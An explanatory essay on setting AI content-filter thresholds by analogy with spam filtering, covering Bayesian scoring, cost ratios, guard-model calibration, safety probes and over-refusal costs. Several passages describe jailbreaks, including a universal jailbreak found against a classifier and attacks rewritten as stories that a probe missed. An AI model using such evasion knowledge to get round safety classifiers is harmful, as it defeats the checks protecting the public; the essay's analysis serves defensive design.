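# Balancing wrongful refusals and missed harm in AI content filters: lessons from spam filtering

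## Spam filters and AI guardrails: the shared problem

A spam filter sorts incoming email and keeps what looks like junk out of the inbox. An AI guardrail is any mechanism that stops an AI system from answering certain requests, whether developers train it into the model or run it as a separate program. Email engineers have worked on this sorting problem since the 1990s, and AI developers, who started on their version much later, face the same two kinds of mistake.

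Around the turn of 2003, a spam filter built by the programmer Paul Graham wrongly caught an email from someone in Egypt. The email was written entirely in capital letters, which made it resemble a Nigerian scam letter, as Graham explained in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003). A similar problem arose in AI in June 2026, when Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A patient who wanted help reading a lab result could have the question rerouted to a less capable model rather than refused outright, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fable redirects biology questions openly. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) listed lab results among the everyday questions that an August update should mostly let through.

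Both cases are false positives, meaning the filter blocked something harmless. In AI systems, false positives are also called over-refusal, whether the model itself declines or a separate filter blocks the exchange. The opposite error is a false negative, or miss, where something harmful gets through. In the month of the Egyptian email, Graham received about 1,750 spams and his filter missed four. For an AI system, a miss might be a useful answer to someone trying to make a weapon.

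Any false positive rate depends on what someone has decided to count as harmless. Graham's two other false positives that month were newsletters from companies he had bought things from. He had never asked for them, so they were arguably spam, and he counted them as errors only because he hadn't been deleting earlier issues as spam. Anthropic has a similar problem. It treats virology, toxicology and molecular design as "dual-use", meaning useful for good or harm, and blocks them on purpose. When the filter blocks an honest virologist, it is working as designed, though the virologist would surely call it a mistake.

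### How a statistical filter scores a message

A classifier is a program that scores how likely a message is to be spam or, in the AI case, harmful. The threshold is the score above which the filter acts. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a design simple enough to work through by hand.

Graham started with about 4,000 spams and 4,000 good messages from his own mail and counted how often each word occurred in each group. A word that occurs 400 times in the spam and 10 times in the good mail averages 0.1 occurrences per spam and 0.0025 per good message, so its spam probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0025), or about 0.98. Graham then doubled all the good-mail counts, which lowers this word's probability to about 0.95. He did this to make false positives rarer, accepting that the filter would miss a little more spam.

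When a new message arrives, the filter picks out the fifteen words whose probabilities lie farthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. For two words with spam probabilities *a* and *b*, the combined probability is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

In Graham's mail, the word "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. Combining them gives 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. In odds, 0.97 is about 32 to 1 and 0.99 is 99 to 1, and multiplying them gives roughly 3,200 to 1 that the message is spam. Innocent words lower the score. If "sex" appears beside a word with a probability of 0.03, the two cancel and the score is 0.5, below Graham's threshold of 0.9.

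The formula rests on two assumptions, and neither is quite true. One is that words are independent pieces of evidence, which is why engineers call this kind of classifier "naive". But a message that contains "sexy" is more likely to contain "sex" as well, so the second word adds less evidence than the formula assumes. For this reason, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, doubted that their filter's probabilities were very accurate, though they found them good enough to act on.

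The formula also leaves out the base rate, the share of all traffic that is actually spam. Graham dropped it because the share in his inbox varied from hour to hour. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that half of all mail is spam, which did little damage for email. But if only one message in a thousand were spam, the same 3,200-to-1 evidence would give odds of only about 3 to 1 that a message was spam, or a 76% probability. The base rate for AI guardrails is probably closer to one in a thousand than to half, since most people who ask a chatbot about biology mean no harm.

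Graham thought the exact threshold hardly mattered, because few messages scored near the middle. That was mostly right for his mail, although one of the four spam messages his filter missed scored 0.88, which was below the threshold. Sahami and colleagues set their threshold at 99.9% because they judged losing a real message to be far worse than seeing a junk one.

### From hand-written rules to user reports

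Before people filtered spam with statistics, they used blocklists. In the late 1990s, network engineers circulated lists of the addresses that spam came from, and mail servers refused anything sent from them. Blocklists produce their own kind of false positive by blocking people whose only fault, as Graham put it, was choosing the wrong internet provider.

Other early filters looked for giveaway words. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) notes that words like "Viagra" and "unsubscribe" also occur in legitimate mail, and that spammers soon learned to misspell them. Graham spent about six months writing such rules. One line of code that searched for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent were very hard to catch, and each time he tightened the rules, they flagged more legitimate mail as spam.

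Two papers at a 1998 workshop proposed learning from examples instead. Sahami and colleagues, at Stanford and Microsoft Research, objected that rules give a rigid yes or no. A filter needs a degree of confidence to weigh blocking legitimate mail against letting junk through. They trained theirs on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. When the filter used only words, 97.1% of the messages it labelled junk were junk, and it caught 94.3% of all the junk. Adding some telltale phrases and about 20 other clues, such as whether the sender's address ended in ".edu", raised those figures to 100% and 98.3%, though a perfect score is less meaningful on such a small test.

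The other 1998 filter, by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin, caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham thought many people would find such a filter not worth having, and that this was why the idea had gone unused for four years. His own filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and at first blocked no legitimate mail. By January 2003 it had produced five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%, though he warned against trusting that figure. He attributed the gap between the two filters partly to Pantel and Lin having trained theirs on only 160 spams and partly to their having ignored message headers. Graham never claimed to have invented the approach, and told Haskins in an interview for the computing association USENIX that he had only found a variant that worked well and was easy to build.

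Open-source programmers quickly adopted Bayesian filtering, as Gautham Koorma describes in an article that 150sec republished from HackerNoon. SpamAssassin, which scored each email against hundreds of hand-written rules, added Bayesian scoring. SpamBayes, a project that grew out of Graham's essay, added a third verdict, "unsure", and put messages marked that way in a separate folder for the user to check.

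Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter, trained with a "delete-as-spam" button, and he was pessimistic about filters that run for a whole network. He turned out to be wrong about network-wide filters. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) describes mail servers as the preferred place for internet providers to filter. The large webmail companies kept the button but pooled the reports, so that one person's click helps filter everybody's mail. Pooling also lets spammers feed the filter bad data.

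### Where AI guardrails sit

The oldest kind of AI guardrail is trained into the model. Developers reward the model for declining certain requests until it learns to decline them consistently. A researcher interviewed in the Communications of the ACM article *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* said this method worked less well once attackers automated their search for jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's guardrails.

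Developers also put separate programs around the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts these programs by whether they act before the request reaches the model, while the model is working, or after it replies. The survey uses "guardrail" only for these outside programs. A broader meaning that includes the model's own refusals suits anyone who counts wrongful refusals, because users often can't tell which mechanism was responsible.

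Anthropic's system illustrates most of the variants. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an older version with one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. Some replies look innocent unless you know what the user asked, so they built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply as the model produces it, together with the request.

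They also used probes. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to each word. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. The arithmetic is similar to that of Graham's filter, which also added up small pieces of evidence, since multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms. But his filter used individual words as evidence, while a probe uses activations, which also reflect the context.

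In the finished system, a probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, about one in 2,000, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. Both figures include correct and wrongful flags.

Graham trained his filter on mail he had sorted himself. Anthropic's staff instead write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block, and train the classifier on artificial examples made to fit it. In a sense this is a return to hand-written rules, though they are now used to create training examples instead of to filter content directly.

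### Who makes the comparison, and where it strains

Koorma directly compares spammers' tricks for evading filters and corrupting what they learn with present-day attacks on AI systems. Biggio (2025), in a keynote to security researchers, dated the first work on attacking machine learning to 2004–2006 and listed anti-spam filters among the early applications of his own research. Others are warier of the comparison. Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, use spam as an example of a well-defined problem, where everyone could agree on what counted as a successful attack, and argue that language models have made the problems vaguer as well as harder. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) looks to cybersecurity in general for lessons, such as those from decades of memory bugs in C and C++.

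These comparisons are about attackers. Spam filter engineers also weighed losing a legitimate email against delivering spam, but applying that experience to AI guardrails is an inference, as are the differences described below. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative" but doesn't mention spam.

The most basic difference is that email users want the filter, whereas an AI guardrail exists to stop malicious users of the model itself. Email users have every reason to report spam honestly, so providers learn from them what the filter missed. Honest chatbot users will complain about wrongful refusals, but a malicious user who gets dangerous instructions won't report it, so AI developers have to look for missed harm themselves.

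The stakes also differ. Graham estimated that a spam takes about a second to delete and that losing a real email is roughly ten times worse. Anthropic made the opposite judgment about biology, accepting a great many false positives because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Even after the August update, it kept blocking some requests that are very probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. But the contrast doesn't always hold. Spam also carries viruses and links to fraudulent sites, as Bhowmick and Hazarika point out, and many AI guardrails block only minor harms such as rude jokes. How far the lessons from spam filtering apply to a particular guardrail will depend on the harm it is meant to prevent.

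A filter can beat spam without being perfect, because spammers depend on volume. Graham estimated that spam drew at best 15 replies per million messages. If filters let through 5 spams in 1,000, a spammer needs to send about 13 million messages for one reply, and at some point the business becomes unprofitable. But if an AI guardrail had the same pass rate and one determined person tried 200 different approaches, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%, assuming each try were independent and nobody suspended the account.

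However, one answer is rarely enough to do serious damage. Cunningham and colleagues worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the harmful questions in a field. They tested for it by asking people to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The testers found one such method against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours of work. So misusing an AI takes effort too, but the effort goes mostly into finding the method, and reusing it takes little.

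## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

After a classifier scores a message, someone has to choose the score at which the filter acts. Decision theory gives a rule for setting this threshold using only the costs of the two errors.

Suppose a request has probability *P* of being harmful. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *P*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is *P* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

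*P* × C_FN > (1 − *P*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*P* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Dividing the top and bottom by C_FN turns the right-hand side into λ/(1 + λ), where the cost ratio λ is the cost of one false positive divided by the cost of one miss. If losing a real email is nine times as bad as seeing a spam, λ is 9 and the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.999. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. In terms of odds, the filter should block when the odds of harm are better than λ to 1.

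Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. The cost of a miss is then how much worse the outcome is if the filter lets a harmful request through than if it blocks it. If a blocked attacker finds the same answer elsewhere, that difference is small, however terrible the attack.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank loses $20 by refusing a legitimate card purchase, because it annoys the customer, and gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one. Approving a legitimate purchase earns the bank 2% of the price, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 purchase once it passes about 2%. The same reasoning supports using more than one threshold in a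 guardrail that covers both rude jokes and nerve agents.

### What a lost email was worth

Sahami and colleagues chose their 99.9% threshold by inspecting the scores their filter produced, without assigning a number to the harm of either error. Solving the formula for λ gives λ = *t*/(1 − *t*) for a threshold *t*. At *t* = 0.999, λ is 999, so they implicitly treated losing one legitimate email as being as bad as letting 999 spams into the inbox.

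Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues made this calculation in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, and thought λ = 999 was reasonable if the filter deletes blocked mail unread. But a filter could instead return the message and ask the sender to resend it to a private address, with the answer to a simple riddle to keep out spammers' software. A false positive then makes a little extra work for the sender, and they set λ at 9. If the recipient doesn't care about making work for other people, λ could be 1. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, also used λ = 1 for a filter that marks suspected spam and leaves it in the inbox. How much harm a false positive does therefore depends heavily on what the filter does with the messages it catches.

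Graham's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to λ = 9, which happens to be close to his own estimate of ten.

To find out whether a filter was worth having at a given price, Androutsopoulos and his co-authors divided the cost of using no filter by the cost of using one. If *N* spams arrive, and the filter misses *M* of them and blocks *F* real messages, the total cost ratio is

*N* / (λ*F* + *M*).

A filter that scores above 1 is better than having people delete all their spam by hand. To score above 1, it has to catch more than λ spam messages for every real message it blocks.

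They tried this on two collections. One mixed 481 spams with 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list. For the other, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, used 481 spams and 618 real messages from one author's own mail, and compared the Bayesian filter with the 58 keyword rules that came with Microsoft Outlook 2000. The best total cost ratios were:

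| Filter and mail | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | λ = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian filter, mailing-list mail | 5.66 | 3.94 | 2.86, at one setting only |
| Bayesian filter, personal mail | 4.95 | 2.83 | 0.15 |
| Outlook keyword rules, personal mail | 2.01 | 1.40 | 0.04 |

At λ = 999, the Bayesian filter did worse than no filter on personal mail. On the mailing-list collection, it did better than no filter only when it used exactly 300 words as evidence and all of the available training data, because it happened to block no real messages at that setting. Androutsopoulos and colleagues doubted that anyone could find such a precise setting in practice and concluded that the filter wasn't safe enough to use at λ = 999.

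The failures came from very few mistakes. One version of the filter caught about 355 of the 481 spams in the mailing-list collection and blocked about two real messages. At λ = 999, those two messages counted as 1,998 errors and the 126 missed spams as another 126, for a total of 2,124, compared with 481 for no filter. A single false positive guaranteed failure, because it alone counted as 999 errors.

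Graham's much better filter would have failed too. In a month with about 1,750 spams, it missed four and had three false positives, which gives a total cost ratio of about 0.6 at λ = 999 but about 51 at his own weight of λ = 10. People used filters like his anyway, which suggests that few of them considered losing an email as bad as receiving 999 spams, or that they checked their spam folders.

### When a miss is the expensive error

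For the most severe AI harms, the ratio reverses. Suppose one miss is as bad as 10,000 false positives. Then λ is 0.0001 and the threshold is 0.0001/1.0001, or about 0.0001. The filter should block any request with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, even if it is 99.9% likely to be innocent.

The low base rate of harmful requests keeps this rule from blocking nearly everything. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, an ordinary request starts with a tenth of the probability needed to block it. To cross the threshold, its wording must be about ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, which is evidence of about 10 to 1. Graham's filter, with its assumed base rate of one half, required evidence of 9 to 1. The two filters require about the same strength of evidence despite their very different cost ratios, because the rarity of harmful requests offsets most of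 the extra harm from missing one.

When the subject itself is suspicious, a question can easily provide evidence of 10 to 1. A question about growing a dangerous pathogen is probably more than ten times as common among people planning to misuse one as among users in general, so a filter with this threshold would block everyone who asks it, including microbiologists. Whatever ratio Anthropic had in mind when it released Fable 5, this arithmetic makes its near-total block on biology easier to understand.

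### Why the scores have to be calibrated

The formula works only if a score of 0.0001 means one chance in 10,000 that the request is harmful. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match these rates, so that, for example, about 30% of the requests it scores at 30% turn out to be harmful. A classifier can rank nearly every harmful request above nearly every harmless one and still give very inaccurate probabilities.

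Guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, are poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence doesn't match their accuracy well. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. They grouped each model's verdicts by confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Researchers usually consider this average, called the expected calibration error, poor if it is above 10%. WildGuard, the best model at judging users' prompts, averaged 14.4%. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

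Jailbreaks made calibration worse. On a set of prompts that attackers had disguised, WildGuard still classified well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the share of harm caught) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues found that simple corrections helped. One is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme.

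Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, blame the way developers train these models. A guard model usually learns to predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", so it can rely on shortcuts. In one of their examples, moving the phrase "credit card details" within a question reversed a model's verdict. Their model instead estimates how likely the whole text would be if it were safe and compares that with how likely it would be if it were unsafe. It had a calibration error of 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, another recent guard model.

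That is an improvement, but 0.0875 is still almost 900 times a threshold of 0.0001. A spam filter with a threshold of 0.9 could tolerate errors that would make a threshold of 0.0001 meaningless. The usual measure also reveals little about scores that low. Unless the bins are extremely narrow, a request with a 1-in-100 chance of being harmful falls into the same bin as one with a 1-in-10,000 chance, although the formula would block the first and allow the second.

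Some of the error comes from the training data and is easy to correct. Lek and colleagues trained their model on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so its score can be read as a probability only if half of all requests are harmful. Elkan proved how to convert such a score to a different base rate, which takes a single multiplication when the score is expressed as odds. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 when half of all requests are harmful. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, the odds fall to 99 in 99,999, or about one in 1,000. The request is then almost certainly innocent, but its probability of being harmful is still about ten times a threshold of 0.0001.

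Elkan's proof assumes that only the base rate changes and that harmful requests otherwise look the same as they did in training. People trying to evade a filter will violate that assumption. Naive Bayesian classifiers like Graham's usually produce probabilities that are too extreme, but they tend to rank examples in the right order, so Elkan recommended finding their best threshold by experiment instead of using the formula. AI developers now do much the same thing with far more complicated classifiers.

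### Google's weights and Anthropic's budget

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured the probe's error rate separately on several datasets and gave each rate a weight:

- 5 for misses on attacks;
- 2 for false positives on hard negatives, which are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked;
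- 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic.

They then picked the threshold with the lowest weighted average error. They could accept the probe occasionally flagging a security question, but they wanted it to almost never flag ordinary requests.

In practice, the weight of 2 did not affect the threshold, because the data used to choose it contained one set of ordinary prompts, one set of short attacks, and no hard negatives. Hard negatives appeared only in training and in the final tests. The threshold therefore depended on the weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic and 5 for misses, a ratio of 10 to 1.

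Kramár and colleagues chose the weights partly by trial and error. An earlier version gave misses a weight of 1, which they raised to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. For the probe design they eventually selected, the change cut misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%, but it raised false positives from 0.21% to 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts and from 2% to 6.7% on short hard negatives. This is a sensible way to tune a filter, but they didn't derive the 5 from an estimate of what a cyberattack costs.

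Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic fixed the false-positive rate first. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset of real chatbot use, and then compared how many attacks each classifier let through. At that refusal rate, their best probe allowed about 1.4% of a fixed collection of attacks to succeed.

With a budget, the developer only has to count refusals, and doesn't need calibrated probabilities or an estimate of how much harm a miss does. Comparing classifiers at the same budget is also fair, because any classifier can catch more attacks by refusing more people. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics which Lek and colleagues cite, gives this approach some theoretical support. It applies to a choice between two fully specified possibilities, here "safe" and "unsafe". For any fixed rate of false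 alarms, the test that catches the most compares how likely the evidence is under each possibility. Real classifiers only estimate those likelihoods, so they get only part of the benefit.

However, the budget applies to WildChat conversations, and a developer's own users may ask for different things. Three systems that Cunningham and colleagues tuned this way refused 0.036% to 0.073% of real traffic.

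### Why rates are not counts

Google gives false positives a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5, which resembles how a spam engineer would weight them. The weights apply to error rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so one percentage point of false positives affects far more people than one percentage point of misses. The tenfold difference in weights therefore doesn't mean that a single false positive is ten times worse than a single miss.

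If one in 100,000 requests is harmful, 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones and almost 10 million harmless ones. One percentage point on the false positive rate is then about 100,000 wrongful blocks, while one point on the miss rate is a single miss. Under the 10-to-1 weighting, one point of false positives counts as much as ten points of misses. That makes 100,000 wrongful blocks equal to ten misses, or 10,000 wrongful blocks per miss, so λ is about 0.0001, the same as in the example of severe AI harm above.

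In general, λ equals the ratio of the weights multiplied by the odds that a request is harmful. The same 10-to-1 weighting implies very different prices at different base rates:

| Share of requests that are harmful | What a 10-to-1 weighting implies |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | One false positive is as bad as 10 misses |
| 1 in 11 | The two errors are equally bad |
| 1 in 1,000 | One miss is as bad as about 100 false positives |
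| 1 in 100,000 | One miss is as bad as about 10,000 false positives |

The base rate of one in 100,000 is only an assumption, so the ratio of 10,000 wrongful refusals to one missed harm is too. But anyone who weights the error rates without estimating the base rate has still set such a ratio, without knowing what it is.

The weight of 2 on hard negatives can mislead in a similar way. Although it is low, using it to set a threshold could make blocking a security professional count much more than blocking an ordinary user. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a hard negative. In 10 million requests, one percentage point of false positives among hard negatives is then only 100 wrongful blocks. The weight would treat those 100 blocks as equal to 0.4 of a miss, or 250 blocks per miss, compared with 10,000 for ordinary users. Each blocked professional would therefore count 40 times as much as a blocked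 ordinary user. Blocked professionals would count less per person than ordinary users only if hard negatives made up more than 4% of traffic.

The spam researchers' total cost ratio also works for AI filters, given the base rate and the number of false positives a miss is worth. Without a filter, the 100 harmful requests count as much as a million false positives. With the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, 70,000 false positives and about nine misses add up to the equivalent of roughly 156,000 false positives, for a ratio of 6.4. The version with the earlier weight scores 5.3. But if a miss is worth only 2,000 false positives, as the earlier weight implied, the earlier version does better, scoring 3.7 against the selected probe's 2.3. These figures come from attacks that nobody had adapted to the filter. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as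 stories, which would lower its ratio to about 2 with a miss worth 10,000 false positives.

### Pricing a miss by what it adds

To choose λ deliberately, a developer needs a rough estimate of the harm a miss causes. By Elkan's reasoning, this is only the harm beyond what the attacker could have done without the answer.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft framework for grading how serious a jailbreak is in cybersecurity. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

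- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 regardless of the other criteria. Reviewers can raise the final level, for instance if there is no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

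The framework grades methods of attack, so it needs some adapting to estimate the harm from a single miss. Capability gain applies most directly, since it measures how much one answer helps an attacker. Breadth matters because serious attacks usually take several steps, and a broad method can supply all of them. Ease of weaponization and discoverability have more to do with how many people will get through, so they affect the expected number of misses more than the harm from each.

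Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so the threshold falls sharply as the level rises. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the last and a level 1 miss is as bad as 20 false positives. A level 4 miss is then as bad as 2,500 false positives, and the threshold drops from about 5% at level 1 to 0.04% at level 4.

The harm from a missed jailbreak also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak scores zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and attackers gain nothing from the same answer.

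Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's outside filters, so attackers already have access to whatever it can do. Once such a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, blocking a commercial model from finding it prevents little harm and still hinders the people who would fix it. Following this logic, Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. It considers requests to find other flaws much less worrying, though its safety margin still catches many of them.

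Anthropic doesn't apply this logic everywhere. Fable 5's filters are meant to block all requests to develop ransomware, even if other models would help. Part of the reason is that blocking this work does little harm to honest users, since Anthropic says it helps attackers far more than defenders. And if every company treated its misses as harmless because another company's model would answer, nobody would filter anything. The argument that help is available elsewhere is most convincing when no company can withdraw the alternative, such as a published scanner or a model that people have already downloaded.

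### If the costs are guesses

Nobody has measured how much harm comes from helping someone make a biological weapon. One person might consider a miss as bad as 10,000 false positives and another as bad as a million, which would move the threshold by a factor of 100. A formula may not be useful when its main input is invented.

Even if a developer never says how many wrongful refusals it would accept to prevent one miss, any threshold on calibrated scores implies a number, and so does a fixed limit on wrongful refusals. Suppose a developer refuses 0.1% of harmless requests and could halve its misses, from 2% to 1%, by refusing 0.2%. In 10 million requests with 100 harmful ones, that would mean about 10,000 more wrongful refusals to catch one more harmful request. A developer who stays at 0.1% is treating one miss as less bad than 10,000 wrongful refusals, even if no one at the company has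 said so. Writing the figure down at least lets other people challenge it.

It also helps to split the guess at λ, the harm of a miss relative to a wrongful block, into the harm of a catastrophe and the chance that a miss leads to one. Most misses lead to nothing, because the person gives up, gets a poor answer or lacks the materials. If a catastrophe would be as bad as 10 billion wrongful blocks, and one miss in a million leads to one, then the average miss is as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks. Both inputs are still guesses, but biologists and security experts can say something useful about the chance that an answer leads to an attack, which they can't about λ as a single number.

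A wrong guess about how much weight to give a miss may also do less damage than it seems. In the Gemini figures, treating a miss as equal to 10,000 false positives instead of 2,000 roughly halved the misses and tripled the false positives. If 10,000 were the correct weight, using the filter tuned for 2,000 would raise the total loss from both kinds of error by about 20%. The opposite mistake would raise it by about 60%. Both increases matter, but they are much smaller than the fivefold error in the weight. These figures cover only one probe on one kind of attack, and a hundredfold error would do more damage.

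If one request in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is more than about 100,000 times as bad as a false positive, the formula implies blocking even an average request with no evidence against it, which amounts to shutting down the service. A developer that keeps the service open must think either that a miss is not that much worse than a false positive or that harmful requests are rarer.

These replies work better for hacking, where attacks are common enough to study, than for biological weapons, where an estimate of the chance that an answer leads to disaster could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A fixed budget for wrongful blocking is easier to defend when the risk is that uncertain, because a developer can find out how much wrongful blocking its users will tolerate. But a budget of 0.1% for every filter ignores the difference in severity between insults and nerve agents, so someone still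 has to decide which harms deserve a bigger budget.

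## Estimating what wrongful blocking costs users

To set a filter's threshold according to the harm its errors cause, designers need to estimate the harm from a false positive. Much of that harm falls on ordinary users, so researchers can ask them about it or observe what they do.

The Pew Internet & American Life Project, a US research group, telephoned 2,200 adults in June 2003, including 1,380 internet users. *Spam* (Fallows, 2003) reported that 30% of email users worried that their filters might block incoming mail, and 23% worried that other people's filters might block mail they sent. These figures measure only worry, because the survey didn't count how many messages people had lost.

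Spam itself bothered more people. About half (52%) said it had made them trust email less, and 25% said they used email less because of it. When Pew asked again in early 2007, 55% said they trusted email less, according to MediaPost's *Users More Tolerant of Spam*. In 2003, 86% of email users usually deleted spam at once, which fits Graham's estimate of a second per message. But 12% of people with personal accounts spent half an hour or more a day on it, and 55% of those who got spam there sometimes had trouble reaching the messages they wanted. People can therefore also lose real mail when a filter misses too much spam.

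Google weighed the two errors much as Graham did. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) explains that Gmail users don't want to miss an important email, but will spend a second or two on a spam email if it doesn't happen too often. Google therefore deliberately biased Gmail's filter against false positives, reducing their rate to 0.05% and accepting a higher miss rate of 0.1%.

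These rates don't show how much extra spam Google would accept to save one more email, so they don't mean that it considers one lost email as bad as two spams. Bursztein uses made-up numbers to show how quickly that trade-off gets worse. Cutting one error rate from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, and cutting it again to 0.1% might raise the other to 2%.

Google makes the opposite trade-off in account recovery, where it would rather turn away some real owners than let a hacker in.

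### Why wrongful blocks are undercounted

People see the spam that a filter misses, but they don't see the real email it catches unless they look in the spam folder. The sender may assume that the recipient is ignoring them. A provider that judges its filter by complaints will therefore underestimate how much real email the filter blocks relative to the spam it misses.

A chatbot user at least sees the refusal. Some complain, but others close the window and try something else, leaving only a short conversation in the developer's records.

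Automated grading can also hide the harm to users. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rate refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favourably than human users do. It found no such gap for refusals that cite a technical limit, such as a lack of live data. A developer who relies on AI judges is therefore likely to underestimate how much users dislike refusals on ethical grounds.

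### The average hides who pays

A low average can also hide a large loss for a small group. If Gmail blocked two-thirds of the mail from senders who account for 0.07% of all legitimate email, and blocked no other legitimate email, its false positive rate would still be below 0.05%.

Political campaigns had this problem in the 2020 US election. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) created 102 email accounts, split equally among Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They signed the accounts up for emails from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020.

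In accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to the spam folder. Outlook sent 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic ones to spam. Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails than for Republican ones. The age, ethnicity and gender that the researchers gave each account holder made no difference.

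Iqbal and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the two parties wrote different kinds of email. They paired Republican and Democratic emails that were similar in features such as length, punctuation and number of links, and then paired them by topic. Gmail's gap shrank for some topics but stayed above 40 points. They concluded that the sender's party appears to play some role.

The evidence of bias in the filters is weaker than it looks, because the researchers couldn't match senders by reputation, meaning how earlier recipients had treated each campaign's mail. They acknowledged that the filters may have learned from voters who marked certain campaigns as spam, and they saw no reason to think the companies intended the bias.

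If that explanation is right, the problem is that the filter pools everyone's reports. Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want, and people disagree about political email. In Pew's 2003 survey, 74% of email users counted unsolicited messages from political or advocacy groups as spam. By January 2005 the share had fallen to 66%, according to InternetNews' *Americans Learning to Live With Spam Agita*. A filter that follows the majority will also block these messages for the minority, including supporters who signed up for them.

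User feedback corrected much of this in Gmail. Iqbal and colleagues moved everything from the spam folder to the inbox every five days in four Gmail accounts. After five rounds, Gmail was blocking 5.3% of Republican emails and no Democratic ones. Doing the same on Outlook lowered the rates by only 5 to 8 percentage points, and reading the emails without moving them changed little on any of the services. But users have to open the spam folder to give this feedback, and the researchers note that users rarely do.

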